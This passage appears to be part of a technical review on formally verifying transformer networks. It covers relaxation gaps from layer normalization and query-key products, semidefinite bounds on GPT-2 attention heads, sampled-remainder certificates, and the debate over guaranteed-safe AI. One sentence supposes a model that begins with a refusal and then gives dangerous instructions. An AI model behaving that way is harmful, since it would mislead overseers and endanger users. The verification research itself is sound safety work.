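The perturbation also passes through layer normalization, which divides by the standard deviation of the vector's coordinates. To bound the result, a verifier must bound the variance, which is the average squared difference between each coordinate and the mean.

Suppose a vector has 768 coordinates and variance 1, and the perturbation can be at most 1 percent as long as the centred vector. The largest possible variance is then 1.01² = 1.0201, where the linear part of the change contributes 0.02 and the second-order part contributes 0.0001. A verifier that bounds each square separately with a line above it gets the same linear part, but its second-order part is 0.0767, which is 767 times the true value. Its upper bound on the variance is therefore about 1.097. The gap between this bound and the true maximum is almost twice the 0.04 range of the true variance.

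Ataei derives this factor for any width d. The exact second-order term on a ball of radius ρ is ρ²/d, while bounding the coordinates separately gives (d − 1)ρ²/d. Their ratio, d − 1, is the effective rank described earlier.

When the possible vectors form a ball, the verifier could avoid this loss by treating the variance as one squared length, because the perturbation changes that length by at most ρ. Inside a network, the possible vectors no longer form a ball, and the verifier usually has separate bounds for each coordinate.

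Many published experiments do not include the looseness that layer normalization adds to the bounds. The standard models of Liu and colleagues subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. The image models of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi have one block each and are not deep transformers with layer normalization. Ataei's bounds for single heads apply to perturbations of vectors that are already normalized. The same methods may therefore do worse on a complete standard transformer than these results suggest.

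### Softmax or products?

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi say that transformers are harder to verify than other networks because of softmax attention. The softmax couples all tokens, and existing verifiers lose precision when they relax it. Ataei disagrees and attributes the difficulty to the products of queries and keys.

Part of Ataei's argument is that the softmax itself is well behaved. With independent score intervals and fixed values, sorting finds the exact maximum, as in Vertex-Softmax. The weights also cannot change much faster than the scores. If some scores rise by 0.1 and others fall by 0.1, the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most 0.1, however many keys there are. This limit is half the difference between the largest and smallest score changes, here 0.1 and −0.1.

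An attention score is the product of a query and a key, which is hard to maximize when both vary. Ataei proves that finding the exact maximum output of a head is NP-hard if the query and a key both vary in boxes, even when the head reads only two tokens with fixed values. In the proof, the output rises with one score, so maximizing the output means maximizing that score. This solves the maximum cut problem, which is to divide a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

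One way to write such a score uses a coordinate of the first token, between −1 and 1, for each vertex. For each edge between vertices a and b, the second token has two coordinates v and w, and the score contains

v(uₐ − u_b) + w(u_b − uₐ).

With the best v and w, this equals 2|uₐ − u_b|. The score is largest when every u is 1 or −1. Each edge then contributes 4 if its ends are in different groups and 0 otherwise, so the maximum score is four times the maximum cut. In a triangle, for example, at most two of the three edges can run between the groups, so the maximum is 8, while bounding each edge separately would give 12.

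Even a good approximation is hard to compute in general. Ataei considers heads of this kind whose score can vary by between 1.12 and 2 in total. For these heads, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always return an upper bound with a gap of at most 1/200 of the range of motion, because such a method could be used to approximate maximum cut more closely than a known hardness theorem allows.

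The problem is much easier if the query is fixed. Maximizing each token's term separately, as described earlier, then gives the exact maximum in polynomial time for boxes and ellipsoids. The problem is also manageable when each word has a finite list of replacements, even if the query's word can change. With 20 words and 10 choices for each, there are 10²⁰ inputs, but the verifier can fix each of the 10 possible queries in turn and solve 10 easy problems. This works for one head that reads the words directly, but in later layers each vector already depends on several words.

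The hardness proofs also require boxes, whose corners represent the two groups of vertices. For two tokens in balls centred at zero, with fixed values, the exact maximum is easy to compute. Ataei leaves open how hard the problem is for balls when there are more keys or the values vary, although many experiments on transformers use balls.

The two views partly concern different questions. The digit results show that a poor relaxation of the softmax can lose a lot of precision in practice, and that a verifier can avoid much of that loss with almost no extra computation. The hardness theorem shows that no comparable shortcut works for all products over boxes, but it doesn't measure how much precision current verifiers lose on these products in ordinary models.

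### A relaxation that keeps scores and values together

Ataei's method is a semidefinite relaxation of a whole attention head. It works like the semidefinite relaxations of ReLU networks, but the unknowns are the attention weights and the perturbations of all tokens. Its matrix therefore has entries for the products of queries and keys, which determine the scores, and for the product of each weight with its token, which determines that token's contribution to the output.

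For the softmax, the relaxation uses the logarithm tⱼ of each weight, which equals the score minus the logarithm of Σₗ exp(sₗ). The true weight is aⱼ = exp(tⱼ). The relaxation requires:

- aⱼ ≥ exp(tⱼ), a convex condition that standard solvers can handle exactly;
- aⱼ at or below the straight line joining the two ends of the exponential curve on the interval for tⱼ;
- all weights adding up to 1.

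Only the straight line overestimates the exponential. If the exponent ranges over an interval of width w and the largest possible weight is a, the error is at most aw²/8. For a weight between 0.4 and 0.5, w is ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.22, so the error is at most about 0.003.

Ataei's main theorem bounds the whole gap by three terms. The first comes from the straight lines and counts only keys whose values can raise the output. The second comes from products of query and key perturbations, and the third from products of attention weights and token perturbations. All three shrink in proportion to ρ² as the radius ρ goes to zero, so Ataei calls the bound second-order.

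At small radii, a second-order gap becomes negligible relative to how much the output can change, while a first-order gap usually does not. On Ataei's two-key example, in which a token's score rises while its value falls, the relaxation returns the exact maximum up to solver precision.

The relaxation is not exact in general. In another example with two keys and a fixed query, one token varies in a disk of radius ρ, and the gap is proportional to ρ² for small ρ. The whole gap comes from bounding the exponential above by a straight line, so the softmax does cause error in this relaxation. But a verifier can shrink that error by splitting the score intervals. Ataei shows that such splits can remove all of the error except the part from products of query and key perturbations, which is zero when the query is fixed.

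Experiments on 8,100 small synthetic problems agreed with the theory. When Ataei fitted a power of the radius to the gap sizes at small radii, the typical exponent was between 2.00 and 2.02 for the semidefinite relaxation and about 1 for a first-order method. The semidefinite result depends on a constraint that limits how much the relaxed attention weights can vary. With a weaker version of this constraint, the exponent fell to between 1.10 and 1.35.

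The semidefinite bound's advantage over the first-order bound shrinks as the attention weights are allowed to vary more. On random heads with three keys, it was 125 times tighter when the logarithm of a weight could vary by at most 0.05, six times tighter when the limit was 1, and only 1.6 times tighter when the limit was 8. All methods were loose for limits between 1 and 8, where attention is split among several keys.

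Like the semidefinite relaxation's gap, CROWN's gap on GPT-2 heads shrank roughly with the square of the radius, but it was several times larger, and no theorem guarantees that rate for CROWN. The semidefinite relaxation is much slower, because its matrix needs rows for the coordinates of every token. For one GPT-2 head, the median time was 22 seconds with five tokens and more than six minutes with thirteen. The relaxation also covers only that head, so bounding a complete model would still require a way to carry the result through the remaining layers.

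## Gaps measured on trained language models

The looseness of a bound depends on the network's weights, so the toy examples and hardness proofs do not establish how large the gap is on a trained language model. The most detailed measurements come from Ataei, who bounded every attention head of GPT-2 small. The model dates from 2019 and has 124 million parameters, far fewer than current language models, but it contains all the parts of a standard transformer.

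### One head at a time

Ataei ran five plain-text prompts of 19 to 22 tokens through GPT-2 and recorded the normalized vectors that each of its 144 heads reads. The perturbation set lets each vector move independently, in any direction, by up to a fixed share of its length, so a radius of 0.01 allows a move of up to 1 percent. The bounds apply to the head's output along the direction of its unperturbed output. Each bound therefore covers a single head and excludes the layer normalization before it.

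The table gives the median gap, divided by the range of motion, for heads applied to the first five tokens of a prompt. Each row covers 720 cases, one for each pair of head and prompt. The linear program is a fast method that constrains each attention weight to an interval and the weights to sum to 1. The semidefinite column shows results for Ataei's own method, which handles scores and values jointly.

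| Radius | IBP | CROWN | α-CROWN | Linear program | Semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.205 | 0.009 |
| 0.002 | 9.1 | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.213 | 0.019 |
| 0.005 | 15.3 | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.233 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 | 19.2 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.269 | 0.098 |

At radius 0.001, CROWN typically overestimates the worst case by 8 percent of the perturbation's full possible effect on the output. At radius 0.01, the overestimate is more than twice that full effect.

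IBP's bounds are vacuous at every radius. Ataei's figures imply that at radius 0.01 the head's output moves by roughly a fifth of the spread between the largest and smallest values it averages. IBP's gap is 19 times this movement, so its bound lies nearly four spreads above the worst case. The largest value would itself be a much tighter bound, because a weighted average can never exceed it.

From the smallest radius to the largest, the semidefinite gap grows about tenfold relative to the range of motion, as expected for a gap proportional to the square of the radius. CROWN's gap grows 26-fold. The linear program's gap hardly changes, so the linear program is looser than CROWN at radius 0.002 and tighter at 0.005. Keeping the lower of the CROWN and linear program bounds reduces the median gap at radius 0.01 from 2.17 to at most 0.27 without solving a semidefinite program.

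The semidefinite bound was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN in every case, but its median time was 22 seconds, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for CROWN and up to 0.7 seconds for α-CROWN. Giving α-CROWN more time didn't help in a test on one prompt. Ataei varied the number of gradient steps from 20 to 500, and the median ratio of α-CROWN's gap to the semidefinite gap changed by less than 0.1 percent.

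Much of CROWN's looseness appears only when the query can move. Fixing the query reduces its median gap at radius 0.01 from 2.17 to 0.113, and the semidefinite gap from 0.098 to 0.022. Letting the query move also allows the logarithms of the attention weights to vary about 2.4 times as far. If gaps grew with the square of this variation, they would grow about sixfold. The semidefinite gap grows less than fivefold, but CROWN's grows 19-fold, so the larger variation in the weights doesn't explain CROWN's increase. This supports Ataei's view that the products of queries and keys are the main difficulty, at least for CROWN on single heads.

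### Where the accurate regime ends

On Ataei's synthetic heads, all methods were loose once the logarithm of an attention weight could vary by more than about 1, a factor of 2.7 in the weight itself. GPT-2's heads reach this point at a perturbation radius of about 0.004, or 0.4 percent of a token's length, because the logarithm's interval for the weight that varies most is typically 240 to 265 times as wide as the radius. At radius 0.01, the upper limit on this weight is typically about 14 times its lower limit.

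At radii up to 0.002, the semidefinite gap was at most 10 percent of the range of motion in every case. This held in 88 percent of cases at radius 0.005, 37 percent at 0.01 and 24 percent at 0.02. At the two largest radii, Ataei also included heads that read nine and thirteen tokens. Very large perturbations can be easy to bound again if one token is certain to receive most of the attention, but Ataei could prove this in only two of 6,480 cases.

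Longer texts widen the gap and quickly increase the computation. Including the heads that read nine and thirteen tokens raises the median gap at radius 0.01 from 9.8 to 13.5 percent of the range of motion. A head uses only 192 combinations of a token's 768 coordinates, 64 each for the query, key and value, and Ataei's program drops the rest without loss. Even so, the semidefinite matrix needs 193 rows per token, or 965 rows for five tokens and 2,509 for thirteen. A text of 1,000 tokens would need a matrix with about 37 billion entries. Ataei proposes a sparser relaxation that grows only in proportion to the number of tokens and keeps the same theoretical guarantee, but has not measured how much accuracy it loses in practice.

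Splitting the score intervals into cases removes much of the gap. The reduction from 8.7 to 2.0 percent described earlier, on one prompt at radius 0.01, required solving 24 semidefinite programs per head, which took about nine minutes at 22 seconds each. For the 24 hardest heads at radius 0.002, the median gap fell from 3.7 to 0.5 percent.

The gap also depends on which score is split. The obvious rule splits the score of the token whose attention weight has the largest relaxation error, but that token's value may be too low to raise the output. Ataei's rule instead estimates how far each possible split would lower the bound. On half of the heads, it reached a median gap of 1.3 percent, compared with 2.9 percent for the obvious rule.

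### From one block to the next

A bound on one attention head doesn't cover the layers before it. To connect blocks, a verifier can approximate each block linearly and bound the remainder. Ataei tested how well CROWN bounds this remainder in GPT-2.

In each test, one token at the input of a block could move by 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 percent of its length, and a head in the next block took the result as input. Each test bounded the remainder's effect on that head's output, to first order. The 132 tests covered four pairs of neighbouring blocks and all 12 heads in the second block of each pair. At the two smaller radii, the attained maximum was within 1.5 percent of the exact second-order maximum, so the reference value is reliable there.

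Before running CROWN, Ataei predicted how loose it would be by adding up the separate worst cases of all the operations and dividing by the exact second-order maximum. The predicted factor ranged from 33 to 722, with a median of 140. At the two smaller radii, CROWN's actual bound was 1.26 to 2.34 times the sum of worst cases, with a median of 1.63, so a typical overestimate was roughly 200-fold. Ranking the tests by predicted looseness gave almost the same order as ranking them by CROWN's actual looseness (a rank correlation of 0.98).

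Two factors contribute about equally to the median of 140. One is the effective rank, with a median of 11. The other, about 14, arises mainly because the verifier bounds each operation separately, so terms of opposite sign don't cancel.

The activation function in the feed-forward network and the products of attention weights and values together account for 79 to 92 percent of the predicted sum. These tests perturb only one token at the block's input, so nearly all products of queries and keys in the block have at least one constant factor and are linear in that token's normalized vector. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how loose these products become when every token varies, and is only weak evidence against Ataei's emphasis on queries and keys.

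Most of the change in a block's output at these radii is linear, and the large factors apply only to the remainder, as in the earlier example of a sum of squares with a linear term. But the looseness accumulates if a verifier connects several blocks in this way, because each remainder bound enlarges the set of inputs that the verifier must consider for the next block.

### Deeper layers and the next token

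Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, went deeper into GPT-2 but asked simpler questions. (This is not the Zhang who introduced CROWN.) They mainly tried to prove that, for a given head and position, the token receiving the most attention stays the same on the whole perturbation set.

The perturbation changes each coordinate of all eight tokens' vectors by up to ε at the start of the model. By the paper's calibration, an ε between 0.001 and 0.002 is 3 to 7 percent of the way to the nearest other token, so the perturbation sets contain no text other than the original.

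The method uses polynomial zonotopes, which extend ordinary zonotopes with products of noise symbols. They can represent the product of a query and a key exactly, so this step needs no relaxation, although the layer normalization before it still does. The softmax preserves which score is largest, so the verifier only has to bound differences between scores.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method reports that the top token cannot change. The attack column shows the percentage in which neither random sampling nor PGD changed it.

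| Model and layer | ε | Attack failed | Polynomial zonotopes | IBP | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first | 0.001 | 72.7 | 70.2 | 52.3 | 43.5 |
| GPT-2 small, first | 0.002 | 54.4 | 50.2 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| GPT-2 small, first | 0.005 | 24.6 | 9.6 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-2 small, second | 0.001 | 78.1 | 47.9 | 26.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-2 small, third | 0.001 | 62.5 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 4.2 |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.0005 | 90.9 | 41.1 | 10.7 | 0.8 |
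| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.001 | 83.1 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

At ε = 0.001, the new method leaves 2.5 percent of cases undecided in the first layer of GPT-2 small, 30 percent in the second and 35 percent in the third, though the third-layer figure comes from a single text. In the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method leaves 70 percent undecided and takes about 45 minutes per text. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the loss in deeper layers to a shortcut that keeps the computation manageable. They track the effects of only 128 input coordinates separately, out of 6,144 in GPT-2 small, and combine the rest into a single error term.

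### Sampled remainders are not proofs

From the second layer on, the results of Zhang and colleagues are not certificates in the strict sense. The method replaces all earlier layers with their linear approximation at the unperturbed input, plus a remainder that should cover the approximation error. The program estimates this error from 30 perturbed inputs and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor, but does not prove a limit on the error. The largest error among the samples may be below the true maximum, so the remainder may be too small for a sound bound. The IBP and CROWN results for these layers probably have the same weakness, since in a similar test on another model all the methods start from the same estimated set.

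The paper defends the estimate by noting that a proved limit also exists and is always much larger. However, an estimate below the proved limit can still be below the true error. The proved limit is also too loose to use. For the last layer of a four-layer test model, it is between 125 and 249, although layer normalization keeps every coordinate in that model below about 2.6 before the learned gain and bias are applied.

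The estimate has already failed. With a safety factor of 1.5, an earlier version of the method certified two next-token predictions that PGD then changed. Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2 and found no further counterexamples in 150 checks on GPT-2, but these tests don't prove that the new factor is always large enough.

The first-layer results, which don't depend on sampled remainders, also contain a contradiction. The second property tested is whether the token with the most attention keeps at least 20 percent of it. At ε = 0.001, the method certifies this in 95.4 percent of 480 cases, but the property survives attack in only 89.0 percent, so at least 31 cases must be both certified and refuted. At ε = 0.005, at least 195 must be. No sound method can certify a claim that has a counterexample, so either the attack and the verifier tested different claims or some of the certificates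 are wrong. The paper instead presents the difference as an advantage over the attack. The first-layer results for the top token show no such conflict, but this problem is a reason to treat them with caution as well.

### Why CROWN falls behind IBP

CROWN certifies fewer cases than IBP in every row of the table. Zhang and colleagues explain this by the way each method handles the 64 products in an attention score. Write w_d for the weights that produce coordinate d of the query and v_d for those that produce coordinate d of the key. CROWN bounds each product separately, so its error allowance is proportional to

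ε² Σ_d ‖w_d‖₁ ‖v_d‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Their version of IBP first adds the products into one quadratic expression and only then removes the signs, which gives

ε² Σ_{m,n} |Σ_d w_{d,m} v_{d,n}|.

The second number is never larger than the first, because terms of opposite sign cancel inside the absolute value. For example, if the query is (x, x) and the key is (y, −y), the score is xy − xy = 0. The second formula then gives an allowance of zero, while the first gives 2ε². CROWN's better treatment of the linear terms outweighs this loss in small models, but not in GPT-2, which has 768 coordinates per token.

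Ordinary IBP would not have this advantage, because it computes an interval for every query and key coordinate before multiplying them. Ataei used ordinary IBP and found CROWN far tighter on the same model, so the two results are compatible. The benefit comes from merging the query and key weights before bounding, much as it came earlier from merging a classifier's last layer with the claim. The reversal doesn't show that intervals are generally better for large transformers.

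### Bounds for a whole model

Zhang and colleagues also applied their method to the complete GPT-2 small model, to check that its most likely next token stays the same. They compared the 20 most likely tokens directly. For the other 50,237, they bounded how far the model's final vector can move, again by doubling an estimate from 20 samples.

On 50 texts per radius, the method accepted 98 percent at ε = 0.0005, 92 percent at 0.001 and 40 percent at 0.002. Attacks failed on 100, 96 and 90 percent of the texts at these radii. Half of the texts at the largest radius are therefore undecided, mainly because of the crude limit for the unlikely tokens. The paper's main table gives 90 percent for this radius, but that figure covers only the 20 most likely tokens. All these results, like those for deeper layers, are estimates of stability rather than proofs.

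Sound bounds have been computed for whole transformers, though smaller ones. In the same paper, α-CROWN certified between 80 and 90 percent of ten test sentences on BERT-tiny, a sentiment classifier with two layers and 4.4 million parameters. To run it, Zhang and colleagues had to replace the model's activation function with a similar one, so the proofs apply to a modified model. Liu and colleagues also verified a four-layer TinyBERT.

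### Newer models, one layer at a time

Researchers have verified parts of newer and larger models, but these parts don't include attention. Ladner and Althoff studied networks that interpretability researchers use as readable stand-ins for parts of a language model. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the vectors at one layer using a small number of active neurons, called features, each ideally with a recognizable meaning. A transcoder imitates the layer's feed-forward network in the same way. The verifier tries to prove that no coordinate of the stand-in's output differs from the original by more than δ, and a binary search finds the smallest δ for which it succeeds.

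Most of their verified results are for GPT-2, but they also report bounds for the stand-ins of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The size of the full model hardly matters because each problem covers one layer and involves only networks with a single hidden layer.

The perturbation sets also differ from those in an end-to-end proof. Ladner and Althoff replaced words with synonyms, ran the model on the changed sentences, and took the smallest convex region containing the resulting vectors at each layer. A bound is valid for the whole region, but other sentences in the intended set may produce vectors outside it. To combine the separate layers into one proof, the outputs of each block must fit inside the input set of the next. For the sixth layer of GPT-2, the sets they used were about five times too small.

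On an early layer of GPT-2, the verifier could typically prove that the sparse autoencoder's error stays below 1. The synonyms change the model's vectors by about as much, so even this bound permits an error as large as the effect under study. Retraining one autoencoder to be easier to verify reduced its bound by about 90 percent. Attacks on the retrained autoencoder also found smaller errors, so retraining reduced actual errors as well as the bound.

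Even after retraining, the verifier could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 most active features. This is partly because GPT-2 itself is not robust to synonyms. Replacing one word with a synonym changes its predicted next token in 21 percent of cases. No verifier, however tight, could certify that the prediction stays the same on a set containing a replacement that changes it.

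### What more hardware buys

Running a verifier on several graphics processors (GPUs) lets it handle larger networks but doesn't necessarily tighten its bounds. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) adapted two techniques used to train large models for the library behind α,β-CROWN. They tested the techniques on two GPUs, using fully connected networks and an image classifier.

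Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and CROWN's coefficients between the GPUs. On a network with 262,144 hidden neurons, this cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But computing good intermediate bounds would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step, so the program uses IBP for those bounds. The final bounds are sound, but they get looser with depth. They matched the original bounds to within rounding error on a network with one pair of split layers, but differed by up to about 6 with two pairs and by up to 792 with three.

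The other technique splits only the stored weights. Each GPU assembles a layer's full weight matrix when needed, then deletes it. This doesn't change the arithmetic, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin obtained bounds identical to the last bit, while peak memory on wide networks fell by 34 to 39 percent. But when α-CROWN runs with branch and bound, the slopes of individual neurons take up most of the memory, and this technique doesn't split them.

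GPT-2 small's weights take up only about half a gigabyte in single precision, so storing them is not the obstacle to tight bounds. CROWN had a median gap of 2.17 at radius 0.01 on one head reading five tokens, a problem that fits easily on an ordinary computer. Extra processors are more useful for branch and bound, which can process separate cases in parallel, as long as the number of cases stays manageable.

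## What a certificate is worth when the gap is large

Suppose the claim is that an output never exceeds 1.0 on some perturbation set. The highest output an attack finds is A = 0.2, and a verifier returns the upper bound U = 1.7. The exact maximum M lies between 0.2 and 1.7, so these results neither prove nor refute the claim. Certifying it would require lowering the bound by at least 0.7.

How hard that is depends on M, which nobody knows:

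| If M is | Relaxation gap | Share of the gap that a better method must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 47% |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 64% |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 93% |
| 1.1 | 0.6 | none is enough, because the claim is false |

A moderately better relaxation is enough if M is 0.2, but the verifier has to be almost exact if M is 0.95. In the last row, the bound is closest to the true worst case, yet no sound method can succeed.

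The number 1.7 is still a proved limit. If trouble only starts at an output of 5, the verifier has already finished.

### Reading a failed proof

Many proofs fail because the verifier's bounds are too loose, even though the model is robust. On one classifier of handwritten zeros and ones, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi raised the share of images certified from CROWN's 20.3 percent to 77.8 percent by changing only how the verifier bounds the softmax. The model therefore correctly classifies at least 72 percent of the images that CROWN failed to certify, throughout the perturbation set.

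When a proof succeeds for one component and fails for another, the second isn't necessarily less robust. Earlier research had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that attend to the previous occurrence of a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences, at a radius of 0.0005 per coordinate. They certified one head on all 60 sentences and the other on only one. They describe the difference as a robustness gap of 98 percentage points, but it is a difference in how many proofs succeeded. On 24 of the sentences, the second head doesn't favour the repeated name even without a perturbation. On the remaining failures, the head may be fragile or the bound may be too loose. Fragility is plausible, since this verifier came close to the attack's results in another first-layer test, but only an attack on these sentences could confirm it.

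Loose bounds can also rank whole models wrongly. In the second layer, at a radius of 0.001, the same method certified a stable top token in 47.9 percent of cases for GPT-2 small and 13.5 percent for GPT-2 medium. Attacks failed in 78.1 and 83.1 percent of cases. By the bounds, the small model is much steadier, while by the attacks the medium one is slightly steadier. Even at face value, these figures only place the medium model's true share between 13.5 and 83.1 percent, a range that contains the small model's whole range. To establish an order, one model's certified share has to exceed the other's attacked share. (The comparison has other problems too. The texts differed, and the same radius may be a different relative change in each model.)

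Choosing models by certified accuracy alone therefore tends to favour those that are easy for the verifier to certify, which are not necessarily the most robust. This may still be a sensible way to choose, because a provably robust model has real advantages.

A verifier that fails at one radius may succeed at a smaller one. Suppose the radius in the opening case is 0.1, the attack finds the true maximum M, and M grows in proportion to the radius ρ, so M = 2ρ. The claim then holds up to a radius of 0.5. If the gap is also proportional to the radius, U = 17ρ and the verifier can certify the claim only up to 0.059. If the gap is proportional to the square of the radius, U = 2ρ + 150ρ² and the verifier can certify the claim up to 0.075.

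The radius shrinks further for more demanding claims. Ataei considers the largest radius at which the gap stays below a chosen tolerance. Making the tolerance 100 times stricter should reduce this radius 100-fold if the gap is proportional to ρ, but only tenfold if it is proportional to ρ². With the exponents measured on a sample of GPT-2 heads, the reduction would be about 55-fold for the linear program and 11-fold for the semidefinite relaxation.

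### Certified radii and changes of wording

A perturbation set for text should be compared with the distances between words. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each of the 30,522 tokens in BERT-tiny's vocabulary to its nearest neighbour, defining distance as the largest difference in any coordinate. The closest pair is 0.030 apart, and the median distance is 0.106. Their usual radii, 0.001 to 0.002, are 3 to 7 percent of the smallest distance and 1 to 2 percent of the median.

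A radius of 0.002 would have to be 15 times as large to reach even the closest pair of tokens, and more than 50 times as large for the median token. These distances are for BERT-tiny only, so the percentages may not apply to GPT-2, whose vectors may have a different scale.

The true mismatch may be larger, judging by another number in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues built a perturbation set from five paraphrases and found it up to 3,500 times as wide as their usual one, which implies a width of at least 3.5. This is hard to reconcile with neighbouring tokens being typically 0.1 apart. The paraphrases may have been measured after the normalization that follows BERT's embeddings, where the vectors are larger. If the small perturbations are also applied after normalization, they are much less than 3 percent of a word change.

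A certificate at such a radius covers changes by someone who can edit the input vectors directly, but not what happens when a user types something different. Zhang and colleagues mention gradient-based attacks and prompt tuning, which trains input vectors instead of choosing words. Earlier work on transformer verification also used perturbations of this kind.

The paraphrase set is closer to real changes of wording. For each token position, it contains the average vector plus any combination

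α₁d₁ + … + α₅d₅,

where dᵢ is the difference between paraphrase i and the average, and every αᵢ lies between −1 and 1. Setting one α to 1 and the others to 0 gives one of the paraphrases. On three sets of paraphrases, the verifier could prove that the top token stays the same in 43 to 57 percent of cases for one first-layer head of BERT-tiny, and in 0 to 57 percent for the other. So bounds at the scale of real wording changes are not always vacuous, at least for one layer of a very small model.

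Anyone who cares about only five sentences can run the model on each one. A continuous set is useful only when it covers more sentences than anyone can list, and such a set also includes points that correspond to no sentence.

Finite lists of word substitutions pose a different problem. Suppose a word has two permitted versions, with embeddings −1 and 1, and the output is 1 − |x|. Both versions give 0, but the line segment between them includes x = 0, where the output is 1, so every sound upper bound over the segment is at least 1. The excess comes from replacing the list with a continuous set. It is not a relaxation gap, since 1 is the exact maximum over the segment, so even a perfect verifier for the segment would not remove it.

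Ladner and Althoff accept this drawback because the number of synonym combinations grows exponentially with the number of words. They enclose all synonyms of a token in the smallest convex region and let the tokens vary independently. Five versions for each of ten words give about 10 million sentences, which a small model could process one by one, but 20 words give about 10¹⁴.

Ataei's exact method for word lists avoids both the enumeration and the continuous set, but it only works for a single attention head that takes the words directly as input. No similar method is known for a complete transformer. Word lists also don't cover sentences that add, remove or reorder words.

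### What an exact bound would leave open

Even if the gap were closed completely, a certificate would bound only one number over one set of inputs, and connecting that bound to safety would require a separate argument.

With a suitable direction, Ataei's bounds for heads apply to a head's direct contribution to the difference between two next-token scores, with the scale of the final layer normalization held fixed. Even an exact bound on this contribution leaves out the head's indirect effects, which come from changing the inputs to later layers.

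A proof about the whole model would establish more, but it still wouldn't rule out dangerous answers. Suppose it shows that the first word of a refusal remains the most likely next token for every input in the perturbation set. The model could still begin with a refusal and then give the dangerous instructions. A user could also phrase the request in a way the set doesn't include. A specification for complete answers would have to define which texts are dangerous, and nobody has written that definition as a formula.

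Stable attention is not always desirable. Zhang and colleagues trained a tiny transformer with two attention heads in its first layer to find a marked token. Their verifier certified stable attention more often for one head than for the other, but the more stable head was less useful because the task requires attention to follow the marked token as it moves. At a radius of 0.02, removing the more stable head left accuracy under attack at 100 percent, while removing the other lowered it to 90 percent. The bounds were informative here, but someone who assumed that a certified head is a better head would have removed the more useful one.

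### The debate over guarantees for AI

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) addresses the missing connection between a network's outputs and harm. It describes a family of approaches that combine a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides evidence that the system meets the specification. The paper also argues that developers should have to demonstrate such guarantees for systems above some level of risk or capability.

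This last demand determines what happens in undecided cases. In the opening example, with a threshold of 1.0 and a bound of 1.7, the developer could not proceed, even if the true maximum is 0.2. If the burden were on critics, the developer could proceed, even if the true maximum is 1.6. Putting the burden on developers also gives them a reason to build systems that are easier to verify. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that developers could plausibly do this without making the systems uncompetitive, though image classifiers trained for tight bounds have so far usually lost accuracy.

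Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that formal verification derives guarantees from a complete set of symbolic rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to one for the physical world. Even with such rules, Dickson argues, a prover would need data about the starting conditions, and those data are very hard to obtain.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says one group of proposals needs a model of biology that would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He welcomes using AI to write formally verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He also thinks that developing only such software, instead of generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive.

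Dickson wrote that most supporters expect proofs of a zero failure rate. One supporter, Martinez Suñe, replied that the specification can itself contain probabilities of harm, so the aim is to quantify risk, not to achieve certainty. This is a fair correction, but bounds on probabilities can be loose too. If a system takes 1,000 steps and the verifier bounds the chance of failure at each step by 0.001, the resulting bound on the chance of any failure is 1, which rules out nothing, even though the true chance might be one in a million.

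A later post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, addresses both critics' arguments. One commenter on the post effectively raised the relaxation gap, calling it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be feasible without being vacuous. The same commenter thought that monitoring a running system is an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. Another agreed that most of the programme is in its infancy but saw real value in using AI to secure software. In a further comment, someone asked how anyone could construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which a proof that a system won't manipulate people would seem to require.

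The general logic of the objection about monitoring seems wrong to me, because a guarantee based on a world model holds only while that model is accurate, and monitoring can reveal when it is not.

 

The measurements on GPT-2 mostly support the critics' view of sound overapproximations, at least for proofs about existing transformers. Fast bounds on a single head become loose when its inputs move by 1 percent, and the published results for the complete model rely on sampled estimates.

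Supporters can avoid part of the problem by verifying code extracted from the network instead of the network itself. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated process that analyzes a network trained to add numbers and writes Python code for the algorithm it finds. The researchers then prove, in the verification language Dafny, that the code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. Because the proof is about ordinary code, it requires no relaxation of the network. But it protects users only if the code replaces the network. If the network stays in use, someone has to bound the difference between its outputs and the code's, which is the problem Ladner and Althoff face with their readable stand-ins.

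The speaker calls the addition program a toy example but takes it as a sign that the approach is not impossible. He or she proposes that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as drugs without such bounds are. But addition can be fully specified in one line, so the example does not answer the critics' question about psychology or biology.

### Short proofs and tight proofs

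If a model has a finite vocabulary and a limited input length, any true claim about its outputs can in principle be proved by running it on every input. But such a proof can be impractically long. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible inputs of eight tokens.

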